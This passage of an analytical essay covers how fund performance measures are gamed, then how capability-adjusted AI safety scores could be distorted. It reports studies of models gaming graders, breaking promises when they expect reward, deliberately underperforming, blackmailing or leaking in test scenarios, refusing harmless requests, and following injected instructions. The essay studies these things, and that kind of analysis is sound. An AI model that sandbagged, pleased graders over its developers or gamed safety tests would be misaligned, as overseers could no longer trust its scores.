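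US rules have closed only part of the gap. In 2022 the SEC narrowed its definition of a suitable index, and since July 2024 a fund's main index has had to represent the whole relevant share or bond market. A fund for small technology companies can no longer meet the requirement with a narrow index that happened to do badly, but it can still choose a narrower index to show as well. Mullally and Rossi proposed a more direct remedy, which is to compare each year's return only with the index the fund named at the time. Funds could still change indexes for future years under this proposal, but the SEC's new definition does not require such a comparison.

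This trick works only when the fund chooses its own benchmark, so it does not affect an analyst who calculates alpha with an independently chosen index.

### Selling insurance against rare crashes

Some investment strategies produce small, steady gains and occasional disasters. In the simplest, a fund sells insurance against a market crash through contracts called options. The buyer pays a premium every year, and the fund pays a large sum if the market collapses.

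An invented fund keeps its money in safe government bonds and sells crash insurance every year for 3% of its assets. A crash happens in one year out of 20 on average and costs the fund 60% of its assets. The expected cost is 0.05 × 60% = 3% of assets a year, which equals the premium, so the manager adds nothing.

| Record | Margin over the risk-free rate | Measured alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Each year without a crash | +3 points | +3 points |
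| The crash year | −57 points | Not meaningful for one year |
| 19 ordinary years and one crash | 0 on average | Zero or below |

Before the crash, the fund earns the same margin whether the market rises or falls a little, so its beta is zero and all 3 points count as alpha. The chance of five years without a crash is 0.95⁵, or 77%, and the chance of ten is 60%. Most managers who tried this would therefore have an excellent five-year record, and many could retire before a crash. More years of data would reveal the risk only if they included a crash.

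In real markets, the premium usually exceeds the expected payout, because few people want to take losses that come when everyone else is losing money too. A fund can reasonably take such a risk, as Norway's did before 2008, but earning the premium is not evidence of skill.

### The manipulation-proof measure

Standard measures can reward trading that requires no skill. One popular measure, the Sharpe ratio, divides a fund's average margin over the risk-free rate by the volatility of its returns. After a lucky year, a manager can raise the expected final ratio by cutting risk, because quiet years then dilute the good result less than volatile ones would. Goetzmann, Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that such tactics can substantially improve popular measures even when trading costs are high. They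 then worked out what a measure must look like to resist them:

score = [1 ÷ ((1 − ρ) × Δt)] × ln{average of [(1 + fund return) ÷ (1 + risk-free return)]^(1 − ρ)}

The average runs over all the periods in the record, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The parameter ρ sets how heavily the measure penalises risk. The score is roughly the steady yearly margin over the risk-free rate that an investor who dislikes risk that much would value as much as the fund's actual record.

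With ρ at 3 and yearly returns, the formula raises each relative return to the power of −2. An ordinary year for the insurance fund contributes 1.03⁻², or 0.94, and the crash year contributes 0.43⁻², or 5.41. Over 19 ordinary years and one crash, the average is 1.166, and the score is −½ × ln(1.166), or −7.7% a year. A fund that held safe bonds would have the same average return but score zero, because the measure penalises the insurance fund heavily for its one crash. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, also found that the measure penalises funds for the risk of rare, extreme losses.

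An evaluator sets ρ so that the benchmark index is the best choice for someone without special information:

ρ = [ln(average of 1 + index return) − ln(1 + risk-free rate)] ÷ variance of ln(1 + index return)

If the index returns 10% on average, the risk-free rate is 2% and the standard deviation of the index's logarithmic return is 16%, ρ is (0.0953 − 0.0198) ÷ 0.0256, or about 3.

The proof requires that a higher return always raise the score and that the penalty for risk make fair gambles unattractive. Each period must count in the same way whatever happened before, so that a manager gains nothing by adjusting risk to suit the record so far. The size of the fund must not affect the score. Market prices must be such that an uninformed investor with the chosen ρ can do no better than hold the index. If an evaluator picks a poor index or the wrong ρ, a manager may be able to raise the score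 by moving away from the index without having any useful information.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the expected score, averaged over everything that might happen, and not the score from a particular record. If the insurance fund has not yet had a crash, every relative return is 1.03 and its score is +3.0%, almost the same as its alpha. The formula can't penalise a loss that is missing from the data. It also doesn't separate luck from skill, and its inputs are whatever returns the fund reports.

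### Smoothed hedge-fund returns

Reported returns can be misleading even without fraud. Late prices for rarely traded assets, mentioned earlier as a source of error in beta, are common at hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors. If nobody has sold a particular bond this month, the fund has to estimate its price, usually with the last known price as a guide. Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov described the effect in 2004 with a simple model:

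reported return this month = θ₀ × true return this month + θ₁ × last month's true return + θ₂ × the true return two months ago

where the three weights add up to 1. Smoothing leaves the average return about the same, because the fund eventually reports every gain and loss. But only the share θ₀ of a market movement appears in the month when it happens, so an ordinary regression gives

measured beta = θ₀ × true beta

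Suppose a fund matches the market, with a true beta of 1 and an alpha of zero, but reports each return as a weighted average of the current period's true return and the previous two, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its measured beta is then 0.5. In years when the market beats the risk-free rate by 8 points, the fund also beats it by 8, but the regression predicts only 4. The other 4 points count as alpha, though they come only from reporting prices late. Measured volatility also falls to √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 62% of its true level, which raises the Sharpe ratio by about 60%.

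Smoothing also inflates the manipulation-proof measure. If the fund is as volatile as the index in the example above, smoothing adds about 2.4 points a year to its score, because smoothed returns understate the risk investors bear.

Getmansky, Lo and Makarov thought illiquid assets were the most likely cause of smoothed returns, though a manager with discretion over prices could also smooth them on purpose. Evaluators can correct for the smoothing either way by regressing the fund's return on the market's return in the current month and the two previous ones, then adding the three betas. In the example, this gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, and the false alpha disappears. The correction works when the evaluator includes enough past months and the smoothing follows a regular pattern. It would work less well against a manager who smooths only bad months.

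### Pay that depends on returns

A bonus scheme can be easy to manipulate even when the measure it relies on is not. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) explains why, using the example of an unskilled manager who copies a skilled manager's record.

Suppose a skilled manager reliably beats the benchmark by 10% every year. Using options, an unskilled manager can place a fair bet that multiplies the fund by 1.1 relative to the benchmark with a probability of 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, and otherwise loses everything. The two records look identical until the bet fails. After five years the skilled manager's fund has grown to 1.1⁵, or 1.61 times the benchmark, and the unskilled manager has a 1 ÷ 1.61, or 62%, chance of having matched it. In general,

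chance of matching a record = 1 ÷ (final value of the record relative to the benchmark)

so only spectacular records are hard to copy.

If both funds start with $100 million and the managers keep 20% of any gain over the benchmark, the skilled manager earns $2 million in the first year. The unskilled manager has a 91% chance of earning the same amount, for an average of about $1.8 million. In the other 9% of cases, investors lose everything, but the manager only misses a bonus. The manipulation-proof measure would give a fund that lost everything a terrible score, but this hardly matters to a manager whose pay cannot fall below zero.

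Postponing the bonus gives the bet more time to fail, but a 62% chance of five years' bonuses is still attractive. A penalty large enough to deter the unskilled manager would also remove the skilled manager's reason to take the job. To cancel an expected bonus of $1.8 million, a penalty that applies 9% of the time has to be $20 million. The manager would have to set that money aside in advance, because someone who has just lost a whole fund may be unable to pay. A skilled manager could otherwise invest the same $20 million, beat the benchmark by 10% and make an extra $2 million, which is as much as the whole bonus.

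The 2010 journal version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, calculates precise limits on how much unskilled managers can take in fees. The amount remains substantial even with delayed payments, clawbacks (which make managers return earlier bonuses after losses) and outright penalties. The paper contrasts pay schemes with performance measures, some of which do resist manipulation. An Oxford summary of the paper gives the strongest form of the result, that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using their returns alone.

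The result applies only to what investors can learn from returns, so other information can help them. Foster and Young recommend that managers disclose their positions and strategies. An investor who can see that a fund has sold crash insurance can work out what it would lose if the market fell by 40%, without waiting for a crash. However, rivals may copy a skilled manager's disclosed trades, and disclosure helps only investors who can value complicated contracts.

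## What the evidence on AI models shows about selection, baselines and noise

Unlike schools and funds, AI has no record of adjusted scores being gamed, but there is some evidence on the other problems. Wang and colleagues' July 2026 audit of agent-safety tests provides evidence on selection, the choice of baseline and noise, although its samples are small.

### Adjusting ranks instead of points

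The audit began with 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. Some models could not complete every test, partly because two of the tests require tool use.

| Test | What a safe model does | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Reads records of what an agent did and picks out the unsafe ones | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignores hostile instructions hidden in what its tools return | 22 |
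| AgentHarm | Does not carry out harmful tasks that take several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Ignores hidden instructions while working in a simulated office chat | 5 |

Wang and colleagues also collected three outcomes from other tests: success at 40 retail tasks with a simulated customer, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in 100 fictional decisions, and safe replies to harmful requests placed in three known jailbreak templates. For the baseline, they ran MMLU and GPQA on every model under the same procedure instead of using developers' published figures.

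The adjustment itself uses ranks:

adjusted rank = safety rank − (intercept + slope × capability rank)

When no models tie, the slope equals the rank correlation. It is 0.8 for these five invented models, where 5 is the best rank.

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Predicted safety rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| G | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| H | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
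| J | 4 | 5 | 3.8 | +1.2 |
| K | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | −0.6 |

To find out whether two measures agree once capability is removed from both, they adjust each one in this way and correlate the results.

Using ranks prevents one extreme score from tilting the fitted line, but it discards the size of the gaps between scores. On AgentHarm, Amazon's Nova-Pro scored 0.75, Gemini-2.5-Flash 0.62 and DeepSeek-V3 0.61. These models hold consecutive ranks, although the gap between the first two is 13 times the gap between the last two.

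The adjusted ranks seem to measure at least one kind of safety. After adjustment, AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with safety under the jailbreak templates (95% interval +0.17 to +0.97). Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so they should still agree after a sound adjustment. But the adjusted AgentHarm ranks correlated at only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaking, so they are poor evidence of safety in general. Even the first result is uncertain, because two models lacked a usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, the interval would include zero.

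### Developers after the adjustment

Wang and colleagues later expanded the pool to 41 models from 12 developers, using only the capability tests and the blackmail and jailbreak outcomes. Models from the same developer tend to cluster in the adjusted ranking. Among the seven developers with at least three models, the effect size (roughly the share of variation in adjusted ranks that lies between developers, after a correction for small groups) was 0.34 for blackmail and leaking and 0.57 for jailbreaks. Leaving out one developer at a time gave effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.39 for blackmail and leaking and 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks.

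Models with similar capability scores can behave very differently. Among three such models, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

A comparison between developers cannot show how much of those differences is due to their safety work. An AI developer usually chooses its own data, base model and safety training, so it has more control over its results than a teacher who is assigned pupils. But because it chooses all three together, its models' residuals reflect their combined effect. Crediting the residuals to safety work would repeat what school districts did when they credited residuals to teachers.

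Some developers build on other companies' models, which is a closer counterpart to sorting. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, for example, has one model based on Llama 3 and another based on Gemma 2. Part of such a model's residual may be due to the company that trained the original.

Some evidence supports the view that safety work matters. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how steady 15 models' moral judgements stayed when the models played different characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as steady as the least steady models. Model family explained nearly all the variation and size explained none, which the paper attributes to choices in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. This inference is reasonable, but families also differ in their data and design,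 which the study did not vary separately.

A developer's residual could instead reflect a habit of refusing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour is more consistent within model families than across them, even over several generations, although the study covered too few generations to establish this statistically. A strict model does well on tests of harmful requests but badly on tests of harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused more on two tests of harmful requests tended to do worse on a test that rewards answering harmless requests.

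Wang and colleagues checked for blanket refusal with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Claude-3-Haiku refused 60% of them, o3-mini 30%, and the other models at most 15%. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation with these needless refusals (−0.01 across 17 models). Blanket refusal therefore probably does not explain most of the AgentHarm results, though 17 models are too few to rule it out.

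### Inability that looks like safety

The residual may also contain an ability that the baseline doesn't measure. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest safety score on AgentHarm among the 18 models that completed the three main tests, but the second-lowest GPQA score. Its AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

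InjecAgent has a similar problem with unusable replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid reply to only 116 of 300 items. Its safety score is 32% if the evaluator counts only valid replies, 74% if invalid replies count as safe, and 12% if they count as successful attacks. Across models, the share of valid replies rose with capability (correlation +0.55), so the rule for invalid replies changes how more and less capable models compare.

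*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with jailbreaks in ten languages. Attacks on CroissantLLM, a small French model, succeeded only 8% of the time, but 63% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. On a multiple-choice knowledge test it scored 21.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Including models like this in the fit would also distort other models' residuals. The weak models' apparent safety would raise the fitted line at low capability and lower it at high capability, so the line would predict too little safety from capable models and make them look better than they should.

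Subtracting a general capability score is an imprecise correction, because a model can know a great deal and still be unable to operate a phone. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested phone-using agents at the moment when the next action would decide whether harm occurred. It separated safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything useful. General skill with phones did not reliably predict safe choices, but it was more closely related to the failures. An evaluator who combines safe choices and failures in one score, then adjusts for capability, would be applying one correction to two outcomes that relate differently to capability.

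*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, deals with the problem task by task. It pairs a risky task with a "capability twin" that supplies the missing permission or information, so the agent can legitimately finish the job. If the agent completes the twin and avoids harm in the risky version, inability is a much less likely explanation for avoiding harm. This method needs no fitted line or comparison with other models, but it does need a carefully built twin. Passing both versions also doesn't show whether the agent thought about safety or refused by reflex.

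### The capability tests and the models in the pool

Among the original models, the capability score correlated positively with success at the retail tasks (+0.60), negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaking (−0.44), and hardly at all with safety under jailbreaks (+0.08). The difference between the first two correlations is fairly secure for this set of models. On the 20 models with both outcomes, it was 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48.

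An evaluator would therefore need a separate line for each safety test, and some of those lines would slope downwards. On the blackmail measure, the adjustment predicts worse behaviour from more capable models, so it rates a capable model with average behaviour as better than expected. Someone about to give an agent access to company email has little reason to make that allowance for capability.

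The negative slope may not last. On the same measure, the correlation was +0.07 across 19 additional models and −0.16 across the combined pool of 40. The interval for the combined figure runs from −0.54 to +0.22, so the true slope could be negative, zero or positive. When Wang and colleagues drew samples from the larger pool with the original mix of developers, the typical correlation was −0.17, which suggests that a different mix of developers did not cause the change in correlation. Newer models may behave differently, but the data do not establish this.

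Even the change in slope from −0.44 to −0.16 matters for an individual score. If a model is 25 percentile points above the middle on capability, its predicted safety is 11 points below the middle with the first slope and 4 points below with the second. The model would lose 7 points of adjusted safety because other models joined the comparison.

Wang and colleagues state that MMLU and GPQA measure static knowledge and leave out tool use and planning. They tried a test of tool use in a pilot, but it rewarded strict formatting. Adding more knowledge questions would reduce the random baseline error discussed earlier but would not fill this gap. A developer whose models are unusually good with tools might therefore score higher or lower on every agent-safety test, and the evaluator would attribute the difference to safety.

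Other researchers have used quite different baselines. *PropensityBench* compared safety with a baseline of LMArena ratings, which come from users' votes. Ren and colleagues had treated the same site's ratings as a measure of alignment, not capability, and found a 62.1% correlation between those ratings and their own capability score. If users base their votes partly on how responsible an answer is, adjusting for the ratings will remove some of the safety that the evaluator wants to measure.

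A reader, shash42, raised the same concern in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post that summarised *Safetywashing*. More capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety work, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. shash42 added that someone could lower the correlation by picking more models with a particular safety treatment. adamk, a co-author of the study, accepted that the correlations "depend both on the choice of capabilities benchmarks" and on the set of models. He did not claim that they would persist in more capable models, but he still thought them a practical starting point for finding safety problems that scale will not solve.

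adamk also suggested comparing models from the same class or, better, the same family. This is close to the precaution of Chetty and his co-authors, who estimated the slope among pupils of the same teacher. The expanded audit makes a rough version possible.

| Developer | Capability and safety under jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
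| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

The averages are close to the correlations for the whole pool, +0.34 and −0.16, so switching to a slope estimated within developers might change little overall. The figures for individual developers cast much more doubt on using one slope for all of them. More capable models were generally safer on both outcomes at Anthropic and OpenAI, but generally less safe at Meta, Google and Mistral. With so few models per company, some of this difference must be luck. Four models in random order show a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in 12.

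Later comparisons within families also give mixed results. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights test of 15 models, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised capability by 0.71 points and lowered safety by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised capability by 0.61 and safety by 0.11. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in two generations of Gemini. The larger Pro model was 0.23 points more sycophantic than the smaller Flash in the 2.5 generation but slightly less sycophantic, by 0.06 points, in the next, so a slope fitted to the first generation would have been wrong for the second.

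Choi and colleagues tested each of ten leading models in ten languages, which let them compare each model's results across languages. Across all 100 combinations, higher scores on the knowledge test went with fewer successful jailbreaks, at a correlation of −0.47. After they subtracted each model's and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03, so a model was no harder to jailbreak in languages where its knowledge score was unusually high. Most of the original correlation must have come from differences between whole models or whole languages, which could have many causes besides knowledge. In Korean, for example, GPT-5.4 and the local model A.X-K1 had nearly equal knowledge scores, 84.6% and 82.4%, but attacks succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 90% of the time on A.X-K1.

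Subtraction may also be the wrong operation. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models that plan physical tasks, and found that their results closely followed a product:

safety rate ≈ planning ability × safety intention

where planning ability is how often the model produces a workable plan, and safety intention is roughly how often a workable plan is also safe. Suppose two developers each raise safety intention by 10 percentage points. If one model plans successfully 90% of the time and the other 50%, their safety rates rise by 9 points and 5 points. A fitted line would give the first developer almost twice as much credit for the same improvement. Dividing the safety rate by planning ability would treat them equally, though division becomes very noisy when a model rarely produces a workable plan.

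### Seven models, then 18

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how well a model recognised harmless records on R-Judge and how safe it was on AgentHarm. Earlier in the audit, with seven models, the correlation was −0.64, and they thought they had found a trade-off between the two.

Such reversals are common in small samples. If two rankings are unrelated, the correlation between them still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

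1 ÷ √(number of models − 1)

which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When they drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Eighteen models were not enough to settle the matter either, since leaving out one developer could move the figure anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

This example concerns two safety tests, but the line used to adjust a safety score depends on the same kind of correlation. If a model's capability rank is eight places from the middle, an error of 0.24 in the line's slope moves its adjusted rank by about two places. Reducing the chance error to 0.1 would require about 100 unrelated models, and models from the same developer are related.

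The test scores were steadier. When Wang and colleagues randomly split each large test's questions in half, the models ranked almost identically on both halves, and every full test had an estimated reliability of at least 0.96. Results for blackmail and leaking agreed less well, so the measure based on those two behaviors had a reliability of 0.70. Under the earlier formula for residuals, adjusting for a correlation of −0.44 would lower this to about 0.62.

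These figures cover only the chance variation that comes from which questions or scenarios a test contains. They omit variation between runs, because each model ran only once per test. On reasoning tests, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that rerunning models accounted for just 0.6% of the variation in results, much less than differences in which systems suited which tests. If safety tests behave similarly, repeating the same test will improve an adjusted score only slightly.

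Varying the conditions may be more useful. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined AILuminate, a safety test in which other AI models judge the replies. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variation in ratings. A judge that is equally strict with every model does not affect the ranking, because it lowers every score and the average residual stays at zero. But the ranking can be distorted if the judge is stricter with some models' style of answer. Wang and colleagues found little sign of this in their blackmail results, where a second grader's scores correlated at 0.97 with the first's.

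The software around a model has similarly uneven effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the choice of software explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety on average, but changed one DeepSeek model's result on TruthfulQA by 47.5 percentage points. An evaluator who tests every model with the same software could mistake a poor fit with that software for poor safety.

A deeper limit is that each model has only one residual. A developer's set of models is the nearest equivalent to a teacher's successive classes. If the developer effect sizes above are treated as rough reliabilities for a single model, the average residual of five models would have a reliability of about 0.72 for blackmail and leaking and 0.87 for jailbreaks. Ratings of developers could therefore be steadier than ratings of individual models. But a company's models often share data and methods, so if the baseline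 missed the same ability in all of them, averaging would not remove its effect on the residuals.

Luck in training is another source of noise. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training have different weak points. Two such models could get different residuals on a short test even if their developers had done the same safety work.

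### Experiments and placebo tests

AI evaluators have an advantage over school districts because they can vary the training while holding the starting point fixed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four small models on five sets of training data with four combinations of settings. They compared each result with the model it started from, so they did not need to predict a model's safety from its ability. Harmful replies usually became more common early in training and then less common, so stopping at a different point could change the conclusion.

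An experiment on developers' safety methods could work the same way. Researchers would take one base model, apply each method several times with different random seeds, and compare the results. Random assignment would remove the selection problem, and the repeated runs would show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers would also have to report capability, because safety training can lower it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), one model's general score fell from 33.9 to 27.3 when safety training omitted the part meant to preserve ordinary behaviour. Such experiments would rate methods, though, and a method that works on a small open model may work less well on a company's largest one.

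Outsiders usually cannot retrain a commercial model, and even rerunning one is complicated because a company can change the model behind its online service without announcing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing a model's answers with its earlier ones. They caught 94% to 97% of the altered runs, including some in which a model was deliberately underperforming.

A placebo test like Rothstein's test of future teachers may be the best available check for models that nobody can retrain. Nobody appears to have tried one on capability-adjusted safety scores, so what follows is a proposal.

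An evaluator could calculate the residual of a copy of the model saved just before safety training (a checkpoint). Suppose two developers' finished models have residuals of +8 and −8, and their checkpoints had residuals of +6 and −6 when compared with other checkpoints from the same stage. Twelve of the 16 points between the models existed before safety training, so safety training can explain at most a small part of the gap unless it worked against an existing tendency. The rest might come from the data, the base model or an ability that the baseline missed.

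Like Rothstein's test, this one could give false alarms, because a developer that removes dangerous material from its training data has done safety work before the checkpoint. Early checkpoints may also be bad at following instructions, which would make some of them look safe only because they fail to carry out harmful requests. The placebo test would also need its own line relating safety scores to capability, since that relationship can differ between base and chat models. Ren and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and one of their tests had a 64.2% correlation with capability among base models and 78.7% among chat models.

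A second version, which needs no checkpoint, would take a test that safety work should not affect, such as one of ordinary skill with tools, and adjust it for the same capability score. If the models that score higher than predicted on safety also score higher than predicted on skill, the baseline has probably missed an ability. The audit includes a similar test. After adjustment, none of the three main safety tests had a detectable correlation with success at the retail tasks, and the largest correlation was 0.23 in absolute value. That is mildly encouraging, but with so few models the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

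Researchers already use similar controls to check whether a model has seen a test's questions in training. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) compared accuracy on published questions with accuracy on reworded versions. Rewording can make a question harder, so they ran the same comparison on private questions that no model could have seen and subtracted that gap from the first. They also showed how the conclusion changed as they allowed for larger differences between the private and published questions. An evaluator could likewise use placebo residuals to estimate how large a residual the method produces when there is no real effect.

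Opoku and Banahene also show why a clean placebo result is insufficient. They deliberately trained four models on some of the published questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the exact wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the two versions therefore detects only about 6 points and misses roughly three-quarters of the effect. An adjusted safety score could fail in the same direction and remove most of a real improvement along with capability. To check, researchers could give one copy of a model safety training already known to work, leave another copy unchanged, and measure how much of the difference remains after the adjustment.

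## Whether developers or models could game a capability-adjusted safety score

Nobody appears to have rewarded developers for high capability-adjusted safety scores yet, so developers have had no reason to game them. If a regulator or a large customer began rewarding high scores, developers would have most of the ways to game them that schools and funds had. A model can also learn for itself what a test rewards, a possibility that schools and funds did not face.

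### Answering "unsafe" every time

Some scoring rules give high marks for answers that involve no judgement. R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues audited, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The paper that introduced the test, *R-Judge* (2024), ranks models by F1. This measure combines precision, the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

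F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of all records that are unsafe. Substituting these values gives

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

In the current release, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so p is 0.527 and labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The original paper compares models with random guessing, which scores 0.513, so it is easy to miss how well a constant answer does.

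Recognising safe records does little to raise a model's F1 score. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of them, more than any other model, and scored 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4%, but its published error rates imply an F1 of about 0.69 or 0.70. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores higher when a test contains more unsafe records, and would score 0.95 if 90% of them were unsafe.

Adjusting for capability could make this worse. F1 on R-Judge had a rank correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, so a fitted line would predict a low score for a weak model. A weak model that always answered "unsafe" would then get a large positive residual.

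Balanced accuracy fixes this by averaging the share of unsafe records caught and the share of safe records recognised as safe. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.52 and o3-mini scores 0.76.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to build such a model, since customers have no use for a monitor that flags every action. That reason no longer applies if the model behaves differently on tests than in ordinary use.

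### Models that learn to please a grader

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a grader, often automated, rewards results that meet its criteria. The model may learn to do what the developer wants or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

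| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If an evaluator gave both checkpoints an ordinary honesty test, and both expected honesty to score well, the late checkpoint would look safer because it would break 9% of its promises, compared with 24% for the earlier one. Yet the late checkpoint is much more willing to break a promise when it expects the grader to reward finishing the task. Subtracting a capability score would not reveal this, because the safety test result is itself misleading.

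The grader's influence also grew over the training run on 14 coding evaluations taken together, though the trend was stronger on some than on others. Other researchers had trained a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests. That version's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 checkpoints had not received the safety training that a released model gets, so the study does not show how much of this behaviour remains in products. But Højmark and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that standard alignment training would remove the problem. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the highest score, so training would not discourage the guessing. The documents also had the side effect of making both copies of the early checkpoint break promises less often than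 the original, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

Models that behave better when graded could inflate safety scores without any developer intending it, and could hurt developers whose models don't do this. If most capable models behave better when graded, the fitted line will rise at the capable end, and a capable model that behaves the same with or without a grader may fall below it. This is an inference from how the line is fitted, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

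### Reasons to look less capable

When safety rises with capability, a lower capability score lowers a model's predicted safety score and so raises its residual. In the earlier example, the slope was 12.5 points for each step in capability. If a model appeared half a step less capable than it was, its adjusted score would rise by 6.25 points, provided the pool was large enough that one model barely moved the fitted line. Models can underperform on tests, so evaluators cannot assume a low capability score is accurate.

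If the line slopes downwards, a developer gains by exaggerating capability instead. The line for the blackmail and leaking measure sloped downwards among the audit's original models, but in the larger pool the direction of the slope was uncertain. A developer might therefore not know whether exaggerating or understating capability would help.

Developers usually want to look capable, because customers pay for capability. With an upward slope, understating it makes financial sense only if

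value of one adjusted safety point × slope > sales lost per step of measured capability

Suppose each capability step is worth $100 million in sales. With a slope of 12.5 safety points per step, a developer would gain by appearing one step less capable only if each adjusted safety point were worth more than $8 million. As long as adjusted scores bring only some publicity, the incentive to look capable is probably much stronger.

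Developers would have more reason to score low on the baseline's capability measure if customers never saw the results. A developer could then publish excellent results on popular tests and do badly on the evaluator's test without losing sales. Developers would also have more reason to score low if regulators or an industry agreement restricted models above a certain measured capability, because a low capability score would then bring fewer restrictions as well as a better adjusted safety score. Some developers' own policies already require stronger safeguards for more capable models, and in late 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits.

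### The perplexity dispute

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of data, and before reinforcement learning. Developers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss:

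loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next)

A model that gave a probability of one half to every correct next piece would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower figures mean better predictions.

Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported perplexity as a shared measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called it the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

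Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), he argued that a developer could make the figure worse without weakening the model, and lose almost nothing by doing so. Customers don't choose a model by its pretraining loss, so the usual commercial incentive to look capable would do little to prevent this.

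Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per piece. Suppose two models both have a total loss of 90 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 150. Their average losses per piece are 0.90 and 0.60, so the second model looks much closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

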